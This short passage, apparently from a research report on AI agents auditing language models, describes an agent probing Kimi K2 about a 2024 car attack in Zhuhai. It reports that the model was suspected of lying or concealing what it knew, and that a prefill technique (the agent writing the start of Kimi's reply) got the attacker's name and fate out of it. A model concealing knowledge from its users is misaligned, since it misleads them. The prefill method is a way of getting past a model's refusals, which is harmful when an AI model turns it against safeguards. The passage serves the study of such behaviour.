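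Another group tried to remove some of that advantage. They asked an AI agent to find out what Kimi K2, another Chinese model, knew about an embarrassing recent incident in the city of Zhuhai. This was a car attack in November 2024 that killed 35 people, which was too recent for the agent to know about. The agent did worse on this than on the group's other tasks, even though its instructions named the city and warned that the model might lie. A person who questioned Kimi by hand about the attacker's fate gave up, assuming it didn't know. In a later run, an AI agent wrote the start of Kimi's reply, and Kimi gave the attacker's name and fate.
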